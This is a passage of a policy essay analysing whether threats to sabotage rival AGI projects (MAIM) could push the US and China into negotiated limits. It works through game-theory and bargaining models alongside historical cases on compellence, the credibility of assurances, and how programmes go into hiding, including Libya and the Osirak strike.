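The bargaining model follows one government's decision and holds the other's behaviour fixed, whereas in game theory both governments choose. *Against racing to AGI* presents the case for racing, which it rejects, as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither state races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to both racing.

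Adding sabotage to this game changes the result. Suppose sabotage stops a racing state with probability *s*. A stopped state gets 0, and a state that holds back gets 3 if it stops a rival that races alone.

| | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race while the other holds back | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Hold back while the other races | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

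At *s* = 0.3, each side does best to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. An agreement would hold once both had joined it, but neither wants to go first, so diplomats still have to get them there together. At *s* = 0.5, each side does best to hold back whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* says that only the order of its payoffs matters, so these thresholds are illustrations. The game also leaves out the downsides of carrying out sabotage, including the risk of war.

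RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race without sabotage. Two countries choose once, at the same time and with the same information, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them then builds AGI. Both tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste. When the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. In the model, the loser also gains by adopting the winner's technology. MAIM's proponents instead assume that the loser could face domination, which makes both the race and the threat of sabotage more urgent.

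Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a game where sabotage is one of the available policies. In the first version, a prisoner's dilemma played once, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium because sabotage is each side's best policy whatever the other does. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might deliver, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry worse.

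The result for repeated play is surprising. Repetition often helps cooperation in such games because a player who cheats can expect to be punished later. One possible explanation is that a breakthrough could end the contest before any punishment arrived.

The outlook improves in Root's models when he adds dangers that both countries share and that accumulate over time, such as misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). These dangers could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Such cooperation would be much less than a cap on the two powers' own projects, since they could agree to keep dangerous AI from everyone else and keep racing each other.

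Root's result is a problem for the organic pathway, because in his basic game both sides can sabotage, and both do, without reaching limits. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that MAIM also includes a shared danger, the loss of control over a superintelligent system, which Root adds only at the end. But then the common fear accounts for much of the effect that they credit to deterrence. These models show which assumptions lead to cooperation, not how governments behave, and in both RAND papers the important assumption is a risk that everybody shares.

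### Would the rival believe it, and would it work?

The chance *s* combines two things: whether the threatening state would really attack, and whether the attack would succeed. Critics doubt both.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that states would have the resolve to carry out sabotage, because the target can deter it. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, and China's leaders might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American policy as proof that vague threats can deter. But if that policy protects the American power grid, it may also protect American data centres.

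Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or on anyone knowing who carried out an attack. The risk of losing a project can make a government cautious even if it could never identify the saboteur. This is a fair answer if the aim is to discourage a project, but it helps less with bargaining, because a government that wants inspections in return for not attacking has to identify itself to its rival.

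The doubts about whether sabotage would work come mainly from Abecassis. He argues that it would delay a rival's AI project but not prevent it, since developers can resume from an earlier saved version. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept going at a slower pace. He had yet to see sabotage halt development, though he calls this a limited sample.

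Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more fragile and say powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Even a delay may be enough if the race is close. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month setback to the United States could have erased its lead.

The model can include delay by giving a sabotaged project some remaining value. The figures below are invented.

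| Case | *s* | Value left after sabotage | Value of racing | Signs if *A* = 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | – | 100 | No |
| Even chance of destroying the project | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | Yes |
| The same, but the rival thinks it is half likely to be a bluff | 0.25 | 0 | 75 | No |
| Even chance of a minor delay | 0.5 | 70 | 85 | No |
| Certain minor delay | 1 | 70 | 70 | No |
| Even chance of a delay that loses the lead | 0.5 | 10 | 55 | Yes |

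If a delay leaves the rival with 70, the rival will not sign even if sabotage is certain. Abecassis infers that an effective threat would have to extend to targets outside AI, which would carry a much higher risk of war. He allows that cautious leaders might give up a gamble that looks good on average, in which case a weaker threat would be enough.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone, 60 per cent that China then delays American work by six months or more, and 60 per cent that Washington gives way. Multiplied together, these give a chance of about 25 per cent that sabotage and the threat of it slow AI down, which could happen without any agreement. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, and moving each of them ten points down or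 up would change the total to 15 or 39 per cent.

Delaney sees a way from there to a negotiated slowdown. If China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own projects, which would make it easier for Washington to agree. American leaders could also say they were slowing down because of their own safety concerns. That would help because, as Wildeford and Delaney observe, opponents at home could portray a deal made under threat as surrender to blackmail.

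### The record of military threats

No government has tried to win limits on AI by threatening sabotage, so the closest large body of evidence concerns threats of military force. For *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), Todd Sechser, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. He includes demands to admit weapons inspectors but excludes demands to abandon plans not yet carried out, such as China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea. By the same rule, a demand to halt a training run would count if backed by a threat of military force, but a warning not to start one would not. A quiet readiness to disrupt computer networks would not count either.

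Sechser codes the target's response as full compliance, partial compliance or none, and counts only full compliance as success. He records separately what a challenger takes by force. Iraq rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, so he counts that threat as a failure, although a coalition later drove Iraqi troops out. By this measure 87 of the 210 threats succeeded, or 41.4 per cent. Other scholars' studies of threats to defend an ally found that deterrence succeeded in 50 to 59 per cent of cases. This fits Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence, but Sechser calls the comparison tentative because governments issue the two kinds of threat in different circumstances.

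The strong did worse than the weak:

| Challenger | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spends more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
| Does not | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| Has nuclear weapons when the target has none | 6 of 33 | 18.2% |
| Has no such nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 | 45.8% |

Threats accompanied by troop movements or other shows of force succeeded half the time, compared with 12.5 per cent of other threats. A show of force poses a problem for a would-be saboteur, who may lose a secret way into a network by revealing it.

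Sechser's later book with Matthew Fuhrmann uses a stricter test, counting a threat as successful only if the challenger did not have to use force. Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, reports the book's finding that nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other states 32 per cent. One of the failures was the American demand in 1998 that Iraq readmit weapons inspectors, which is close to what MAIM's proponents hope to achieve. Nuclear-armed states had only ten successes, and three of them come from a single event, the threat by the United States, Britain and France that made Serb forces withdraw heavy weapons from around Sarajevo.

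Some of the book's reasons for these failures apply less to AI. The threat of a nuclear strike is hard to believe because a strike is a poor way to take territory or change a government, but sabotaging an AI project would directly serve the aim of stopping it. A government that feared domination by a rival's superintelligence would also have a great deal at stake, though challengers usually have less at stake than targets defending what they already own. The book's point that carrying out the threat would badly harm the challenger still applies, at least to physical attacks on a nuclear power.

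The record also contains few threats between major powers, the cases that matter most here. Only 20 of the 242 pairs of challenger and target involved one major power threatening another. Governments also choose when to make threats, so raw success rates cannot show what a threat between Washington and Beijing would achieve.

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, offers an explanation for why strong states get poor results from threats. A target that gives in to a powerful challenger may look like an easy victim for further demands, which gives it a reason to resist. The challenger can make up for this loss of reputation with a side payment or a smaller demand, but strong states tend to underestimate the loss and offer too little. His example is the crisis of 1939, when Finland refused the Soviet Union's territorial demands and the Soviet army invaded.

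The bargaining model can also include the harm a rival suffers from looking weak. At *s* = 0.5, the race is worth 50 to the rival and the agreement 60, so it should sign. If looking weak lowers the agreement's value by 15, to 45, the rival refuses. A concession worth 10, such as easier access to advanced chips, raises that value to 55, and the rival signs. A threatening government that considered only its own ability to sabotage would not see the need for the concession.

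## Why a threat needs a believable promise to stop

Even a rival willing to look weak has to consider whether giving in will make it safe. If it expects saboteurs to attack its data centres whether or not it halts its AI project, it has no reason to halt. Thomas Schelling held that a threat coerces only if the target can avoid the pain by giving in. A gunman who shouts "stop or I'll shoot" is also promising not to shoot if the other man stops, though the other man may not believe him.

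That promise failed in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein's government destroyed its programme for weapons of mass destruction and let inspectors in, but it admitted only what it thought they already knew, and the sanctions stayed. Saddam saw no way to escape the sanctions, so he defied them. In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) quotes him telling his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

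### The assurance dilemma

Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, describes an assurance dilemma in which a government that makes its threat more believable tends to make its promise of restraint less believable. Troops on a border show that a government is willing to invade, but they also look like the first stage of an invasion that will come whatever the target does.

Targets often have good reason to distrust a promise to stop. A threatener may negotiate without wanting a deal, as in 1941, when Japanese diplomats kept negotiating with the United States after Tokyo had decided on war. Even a sincere government may fail to keep its promise. If it has several quarrels with the target, a concession on one may bring no relief because the punishment continues over another. In 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in exchange for five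 detained Americans. Iran released them. Before it could use the money, Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again.

A threatening government can also lose control of its allies or its legislature, which may keep punishing the target. Or it may change its mind about stopping when it learns what the target was hiding, so a state that admits to a secret project in order to end the pressure may give its rival a reason to attack.

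Pauly distinguishes the promise to stop from a reward, because the promise offers only the absence of the threatened harm. This limits what the side payment Sechser proposes as a remedy can achieve. Easier access to advanced chips may compensate a rival for looking weak, but it does not assure the rival that its data centres are safe from sabotage.

Pauly's evidence is mostly historical. He counts 21 attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes with threats of sanctions or force, and finds that 15 of them, or 71 per cent, won some concession. The rate in Sechser's data is 41 per cent, but Pauly counts any concession, even a cancelled purchase. He supports his theory with the timing of decisions in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, rather than with the success rate. He finds that governments usually gave way just after coming to trust the promise more, rather than to fear the threat more.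 Iran's decision to scale back its weapons work in 2003 fits less well, because it followed the American invasion of Iraq and nobody had tried to reassure Iran. Pauly replies that this concession was only partial.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, writing in the *Journal of Politics*, tested part of the argument with survey experiments, which compare people's responses to different versions of a hypothetical situation. Pauly summarises the result as showing that a reputation for breaking past bargains can weaken a government's assurances in later disputes. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite the same work as evidence that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more believable. A respondent reading a scenario risks nothing, unlike a government deciding whether to halt a project it thinks vital, so the experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of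 its size.

### Adding the promise to the bargaining model

The basic bargaining model assumes that sabotage stops once the rival signs. Let *q* be the chance that the rival suffers the threatened harm even after it complies, and suppose that this harm wipes out the value of the agreement. The rival then signs only if

(1 − *q*)*A* ≥ (1 − *s*)*V*.

With the earlier figures of *A* = 60 for the agreement, *V* = 100 for an undisturbed race and *s* = 0.5 for the chance of sabotage, a rival that fully trusts the promise signs, because the agreement is worth 60 and racing under the threat is worth 50. If the rival's distrust is *q* = 0.3, the agreement is worth only 42 and the rival refuses, although neither the threat nor the offer has changed. The rival refuses whenever *q* is above 1 − 50/60, or about 0.17.

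| Chance of sabotage if it races (*s*) | Chance of harm if it complies (*q*) | Value of signing | Value of racing | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 51 | 50 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 42 | 50 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 42 | 30 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 24 | 30 | No |

The last two rows show the assurance dilemma. A stronger threat saves the agreement if *q* stays at 0.3, but not if it also raises *q* to 0.6. In general, strengthening the threat makes signing more attractive relative to racing as long as *q* rises by less than *V*/*A* times the rise in *s*. That ratio is 1.67 here, so if *s* rose by 10 points, *q* could rise by 16 and the stronger threat would still help. A better offer lowers this limit, because a rival that values the agreement more also loses more when the other side breaks its word.

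A government may stand to lose more than the agreement. If it thought its rival might overthrow it after it complied, it would also subtract that loss from the agreement's value. If it put the loss at 100, the agreement would be worth 60(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, and it would refuse at any *q* above about 6 per cent.

### Why sabotage is a hard case

A government that threatens an air strike can withdraw its aircraft, and its rival can confirm this by satellite. If it threatens to sabotage the rival's networks instead, it has no comparable way to prove that it has backed down. It could disclose one way in and say that there were no others, but the rival could not confirm this. Patell and Guest suggest that hackers such as Volt Typhoon, a group that American agencies link to the Chinese state, may already have something like an off switch for the power supply of important American military data centres.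 If Beijing promised never to use it, Washington would have to take its word or find and close every route itself.

One of Pauly's remedies also works badly here. He recommends that a threatener show the target how much it already knows, so that a confession will reveal little. But a spy agency that shows what it knows about an AI project may reveal how it found out, and lose the access its threat of sabotage depends on.

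Data centres also fail by accident. Suppose a complying state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is secretly breaking the promise. Suppose it also puts the chance of a serious, unexplained failure within a year at 10 per cent if the rival is honest and 50 per cent if it is cheating. After one such failure, by Bayes' rule, the state should put the chance that its rival is cheating at 0.10/0.18, or about 56 per cent, even if the cause was a faulty cooling system. Better ways of tracing attacks would help. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, calls the ability to trace them "unequivocally desirable" in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

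The most lasting problem is that a state that halts while its rival carries on may never catch up, and as the gap widens it becomes less able to punish a broken promise. Czechoslovakia was in this position in 1938, when it ceded the Sudetenland to Germany and lost its border fortifications. Patell and Guest describe the same difficulty from the stronger side, calling it the power-shift problem. A promise that a government has good reason to keep today may hardly restrain it once AI has made it far more powerful. They also describe a type-shift problem, in which new people take office or current officials change their aims.

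The United States and China could probably each answer sabotage with sabotage, and Pauly expects threats between evenly matched powers to be more reassuring for this reason. He also thinks deterrence requires less reassurance than compellence, since the threatener has not yet started anything it must promise to stop. A believable promise would therefore be easier to pair with a warning against building superintelligence in the future than with a demand to shut down a training run.

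### Does halting cost as much as being attacked?

Rehman and colleagues object that halting a project is about as bad for a state as having it sabotaged. This is roughly right if only one side halts. That state keeps its buildings and chips, but it loses the race whether it halts or is sabotaged, and keeping them matters little if it expects the winner to dominate it.

The objection is much weaker against a mutual halt. Both projects stop, so neither state falls behind the other. Each can go on running ordinary AI services in its data centres and could resume its project if the other cheated. An attacked state has to rebuild before it can resume, and it may also be at war.

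Which of these comparisons applies depends on how believable the promise is. As *q* rises, even a fair mutual halt loses its advantage, because the state increasingly expects to give up its project and be attacked anyway. The objection therefore holds for a one-sided demand or a promise that nobody believes, but it does not show that every halt would be as bad as an attack.

### Libya, 2003 and 2011

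Libya is the usual example of a state that complied and later suffered for it. American aircraft bombed the country in 1986, and Pauly argues that Muammar Qaddafi kept pursuing nuclear weapons afterwards because he concluded that Washington wanted to remove him and that no concession would change that. In 1992 the Bush administration rebuffed a Libyan approach.

The deadlock eased once the United States scaled back its aims and separated its demands. In August 1998 the United States and Britain offered to lift United Nations sanctions if Libya surrendered two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. American sanctions would remain until Libya dealt with its weapons programmes. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, the United Nations suspended its sanctions, and Libya began secret talks with the United States and Britain the next month.

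A more frightening threat did not make Qaddafi disarm sooner. According to Libya's foreign minister, President George W. Bush sent word in 2001 that he would destroy Libya's weapons if Qaddafi did not get rid of them. Around the end of that year, Libya paid at least $100 million to the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan for a uranium enrichment plant. Qaddafi's son approached British intelligence in early 2003, and talks opened in March, just before the invasion of Iraq. The invasion made Qaddafi suspect a trap. American and British officials kept people who might derail the talks out of them, and showed the Libyans what they had learned by penetrating Khan's network. Libya gave up its programme that December.

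In 2011 American and British aircraft helped Libyan rebels to overthrow Qaddafi, and the rebels killed him.

Pauly counts this as a broken assurance, and other governments might understandably agree. The leaders who made the bargain had left office, and their successors found a new reason to attack Gaddafi, who no longer had a weapons programme to bargain with. North Korean officials had this history in mind when they quarrelled with Washington over a "Libya model" in May 2018.

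One reason to doubt that lesson is that the intervention was a response to Qaddafi's violence against an uprising, and the 2003 bargain had not promised to protect him from his own people. It is also unclear whether he gave up anything that would have saved him. By 2002 his engineers had one working group of nine centrifuges, and nobody can say whether they would have built a bomb by 2011. Iran had more reason than most to study his fate, yet it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions it had agreed to lift, which makes Iran a clearer example of a broken promise than Libya.

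Pauly's account of 2003 also relies on American and British participants, because few Libyan records are available. Those negotiators have reason to credit their own diplomacy, and the invasion of Iraq may have done more to frighten Qaddafi into a deal than they say.

The main difference from Libya is that the United States and China would both keep their nuclear weapons. Fearon, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with a large lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If leaders agree with him, a complying power risks losing its place in the world but not its government, and it can tolerate a *q* nearer to 17 per cent than to 6. If they believe that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence, they are much more likely to fear Qaddafi's fate.

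### Making the promise believable

The simplest way to make the promise believable is to say exactly what the threat covers and what would end it. The United States and China also disagree about Taiwan, trade and chip exports. If Beijing thought an American threat of sabotage covered all of these, it could not be sure that halting a training run would make it any safer. The 1998 offer to Libya avoided this problem by attaching a separate penalty to each demand. Domestic politics makes it difficult to limit a threat this way, because groups with other grievances against the target will not want to lose their leverage.

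Delivering a threat privately helps with such groups. The Clinton administration kept its talks with Libya secret partly because the families of the Lockerbie victims would have fought them. A private threat also lets the target give way with less embarrassment. But private promises are easy to disown, and a later government may not feel bound by them. Patell and Guest treat them as cheap talk, meaning statements that are easy to make and so prove little. They still value regular diplomacy, because repeated contact gives each side some warning if the other's intentions are changing.

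Reciprocal restraint requires both sides to give something up. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that rivals reduce tension in steps, with each concession inviting a matching one. Pauly's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* similarly favours conventional arms control as a way to reassure an adversary without abandoning deterrence. If rivals limited AI in small matching steps, a side whose rival broke a promise would lose only its latest concession, and neither side would fall far behind. The method is slow, which is a serious weakness if superintelligence is only a few years away.

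Mazarr wants the United States and China to commit formally not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States could make the pledge official doctrine and be open about its military posture. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, but he sees the pledge as a base for further steps, such as cooperating to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons.

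In the bargaining model, if the rival believes an unconditional pledge of this kind, *s* falls to 0 and the race is again worth 100, more than an agreement worth 60. Mazarr can accept this because he is trying to prevent a war, and his strategy has the United States continue to invest in AI. Someone who wants limits would need a narrower pledge, such as a promise that neither side will sabotage a project that stays within agreed bounds. That would lower *q* without changing *s*.

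Each government could also support its promise by leaving its own AI facilities open to attack, so that the other could punish a breach. Mueller lists this among the options for reassurance, but notes that it works only if the rival believes it could do enough damage. This would be hard to arrange in the United States, where the facilities are numerous and belong to several private companies. Leaving facilities open to a rival also conflicts with protecting them from everyone else.

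*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, is the most detailed study of such measures. It examines a related promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. In their model, a state that is about to gain an overwhelming advantage makes this promise, and its rival decides whether to start a preventive war first. The promise holds only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much by breaking its word as it would gain from domination. Spending money to show good intentions does not help, because an aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding the war and would be just as willing to spend.

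Ordinary political penalties look too small to reach *D*. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state might care little what other countries thought. Patell and Guest therefore propose combining several measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave, although nobody can yet make systems follow them reliably. Congress could also tighten its oversight of covert action, which would probably include sabotage. At present, a president who cites extraordinary circumstances may limit notice of an operation to eight senior members of Congress. But a foreign government could not see the secret briefings and would have to trust the members who attended them.

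Their more speculative ideas come closer to making *m* large. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The same arrangement could support a promise not to sabotage a complying rival, if someone could prove who was behind an attack. Penalties could also take effect automatically, as under the 2015 agreement with Iran, where United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violation unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. An automatic penalty is harder to evade, but a false alarm could trigger it.

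Patell and Guest think it would be hard to reassure a rival with a promise if the rival was certain that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it. They are more hopeful about a rival that doubts either point, because the promise then only has to lower the rival's fear below the level at which it would go to war. The bargaining model has a similar threshold, since *q* has to fall below 0.17 but not to zero.

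Hendrycks and Khoja reject assurances about superintelligence altogether. They write that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use it only peacefully. They may be right about a state that already has superintelligence, but their argument also creates a problem for their own plan. A government told to halt will ask why it should believe that the threatener will halt too, and by their reasoning it should not take the threatener's word. Both sides would need to be under inspection before either fell far behind.

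## How threats can drive AI projects into secrecy

Mutual inspection has to start with a list of sites, and a government that expects sabotage has good reason to leave its most important AI projects off the list. A saboteur would target its largest data centres first. The government can hide a project, spread the work over many smaller sites, or harden its existing sites, for instance by putting them underground.

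Concealment, dispersal and hardening all make sabotage harder, but they do not harm an agreement equally. Nobody can count a concealed project against a cap on training. A dispersed project may stay visible, but inspectors have to check many more buildings and work out which belong to the same project. Hardening does the least harm to verification, since a buried data centre still has an address, an electricity supply and a staff. It mainly weakens the threat of sabotage, and so the other side's means of punishing a breach.

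### Adding a hidden project to the model

The basic bargaining model lets the rival either sign an agreement worth 60 or race in the open. The open race is worth 100 if nobody threatens it and 50 if sabotage has an even chance of stopping it. Hiding adds another option. If *s*ₕ is the chance that sabotage stops a hidden project and *h* is the cost of hiding it, a secret race is worth

(1 − *s*ₕ)*V* − *h*.

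Suppose hiding lowers the rival's payoff by 10, through slower work and duplicated equipment, and cuts the chance of sabotage to 0.2. The secret race is then worth 80 − 10 = 70 to the rival, more than either the agreement or the open race. Without the threat, the rival would have had no reason to hide.

| Situation | Open race | Secret race | Agreement | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 100 | 90 | 60 | Races openly |
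| Threat; hidden projects are hard to find (*s*ₕ = 0.2) | 50 | 70 | 60 | Races in secret |
| Threat; hidden projects are easier to find (*s*ₕ = 0.5) | 50 | 40 | 60 | Signs |
| Threat; hard to find, but hiding costs 25 | 50 | 55 | 60 | Signs |

If only one of the two figures changes, the rival signs once *s*ₕ reaches 0.3 or the loss from hiding reaches 20. The threat helps only if the other side can find hidden projects or if hiding slows them a lot.

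Threatening more destructive sabotage can partly make up for poor detection. The chance *s*ₕ is the chance of finding the hidden project multiplied by the chance of stopping it once found, so an *s*ₕ of 0.2 might be 0.4 × 0.5. If sabotage always stopped the projects it targeted, *s*ₕ would rise to 0.4 and the rival would sign. But if a government would find fewer than three in ten hidden projects, even sabotage that always worked would not get the rival to sign.

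Inspections require the rival's consent. If the rival signs an agreement, inspections might raise *s*ₕ to 0.5, which makes cheating worth 40 and compliance the better choice. But if it doesn't sign, there are no inspections, and its secret project is still worth 70. Inspections can therefore preserve an agreement more easily than they can bring one about. To get the rival to sign, the threatening state has to find hidden projects by means that need no permission, such as satellites, spies, defectors and records of chip sales.

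### What inspectors learn besides compliance

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the openness a state needs to prove it is keeping its promises can also show its rival how to attack, which is why states don't simply offer that proof. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain arms races, they argue, because a state could always open its territory until its rival was satisfied.

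In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. The watching state can respond with what they call a costly action, which covers invasion, limited strikes, covert operations, sanctions and an arms build-up of its own. An agreement deters secret arming if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here τ is the chance that monitoring exposes the cheat, and λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds within one period. *S* is the value that the agreement creates and that its collapse would destroy. *G* is what a successful cheat gains compared with being caught and punished, *k* is the cost of trying, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the expected loss from exposure, which includes λ because a new weapon reveals the cheating as soon as it exists. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

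The faster a secret effort can succeed (λ) and the more it would change the balance of power (*G*), the better the monitoring has to be. If AI that improves itself could deliver a decisive lead within months, both would be high, and limits on it would need very close monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum on what inspectors can learn, above which the watching state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of inspection suits both sides. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum, and in their model a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

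Preparations to sabotage a rival's data centre are meant to make the rival want an agreement, but they plausibly also reduce how much inspection it can safely accept. Inspections can reveal how the data centre is laid out and who works there, which is more useful to a government that has prepared to disrupt it.

In the bargaining model, such inspections raise *q*, the chance that the rival suffers the threatened harm even if it complies. At *q* = 0.1, the agreement is worth 54 instead of 60, and hiding remains attractive until *s*ₕ reaches 0.36.

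Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily each could be monitored. A battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign agents could watch, and the British Admiralty thought inspection of ship numbers "clearly unnecessary". Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down. If France had learned of the "bareness of the cupboard", it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

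A very large data centre takes a long time to build and is hard to disguise. Its use is easier to hide, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions.

### Iraq after the Osirak strike

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor in Iraq that was not yet running. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its declared nuclear sites were open to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). French technicians also worked at the reactor and filed daily reports.

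According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, the Iraqi nuclear programme had 400 scientists and $400 million before the strike, and grew to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. These figures come from two former Iraqi scientists, Khidhir Hamza and Jafar Dhia Jafar, and Reiter acknowledges that others dispute Hamza's honesty. He also doesn't say what period the sums of money cover. Still, even if the true later staff figure were only half as large, the workforce would have grown almost ninefold.

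*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) concludes from newer Iraqi sources that the strike set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. In an earlier article quoted by the New Statesman, Braut-Hegghammer dated the programme's start to September 1981 and described a separate organisation with its own staff and ample funding. Reiter instead thinks the strike enlarged an existing ambition, because Hamza's memoir reports that in December 1979 Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a bomb. Both accounts describe the later programme as secret.

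Iraq stayed in the treaty. Jafar, who came to run the programme, persuaded Saddam that withdrawing would give away their intentions: "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." IAEA inspectors could go on confirming that the reactor lay in ruins while Iraq built elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their industrial sites. The agreement and its inspections remained in force, but the outside world learned very little from them about the programme that mattered.

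Some American officials expected this. According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), the State Department's intelligence branch judged at the time, before anyone knew how Iraq's programme would turn out, that the raid had set it back only temporarily and might have done more harm than good. The analysts also predicted that Iraq would spend years trying to evade inspectors.

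The best counterargument is that Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett credited the strike with this, because it forced Iraq to switch from making plutonium in the reactor to enriching uranium, which proved very difficult. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower, but adds that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade after the strike.

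Reiter doubts that Iraq could have built a bomb with plutonium from the reactor. The Iraqis expected it to make about 2 kilograms a year, and even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5. Diverting enough for one weapon would have meant moving radioactive rods about 1,200 times in front of French staff, and France could have cut off the fuel it supplied.

A strike that delays a bomb can still harm negotiated limits. Even if Tamsett is right that Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor delayed Iraq's bomb, Iraq replaced a reactor where many foreign technicians worked with a programme that inspectors did not discover until after the Gulf War.

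Osirak is still an imperfect guide to the effects of threats, because Israel bombed the reactor without relying on a threat. Israel had tried milder sabotage in 1979, when its agents damaged the reactor's cores at a French factory, but Iraq carried on with the visible project. This might mean covert sabotage does not drive a programme into hiding, or only that Iraq could not do without its French suppliers. The Iran–Iraq War, which began in 1980, may also have persuaded Saddam to spend more on weapons.

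### When an innocent state refuses inspection

Supporters of such threats can reply that fear of a mistaken attack gives harmless projects a reason to disclose their work. Only dangerous projects would then stay hidden, so refusing inspectors would be a sign of danger. Iraq in the 1990s is a strong counterexample, because it obstructed weapons inspectors even though it had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991.

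Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on Gregory Koblentz's research, argue that it did so because the inspections endangered Saddam. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspecting it would have revealed how his guards protected him. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether giving way to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

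Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might be obstructing inspections to protect the regime. The United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this trade-off the inspections would have satisfied Washington and there would have been no war. That is hard to establish, since the American government had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. But the case does show that a state without the forbidden weapons can behave like one that has them.

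A Chinese laboratory with nothing forbidden to hide could give the same misleading impression by refusing American inspectors whom it suspected of choosing targets.

### Do strikes usually drive programmes underground?

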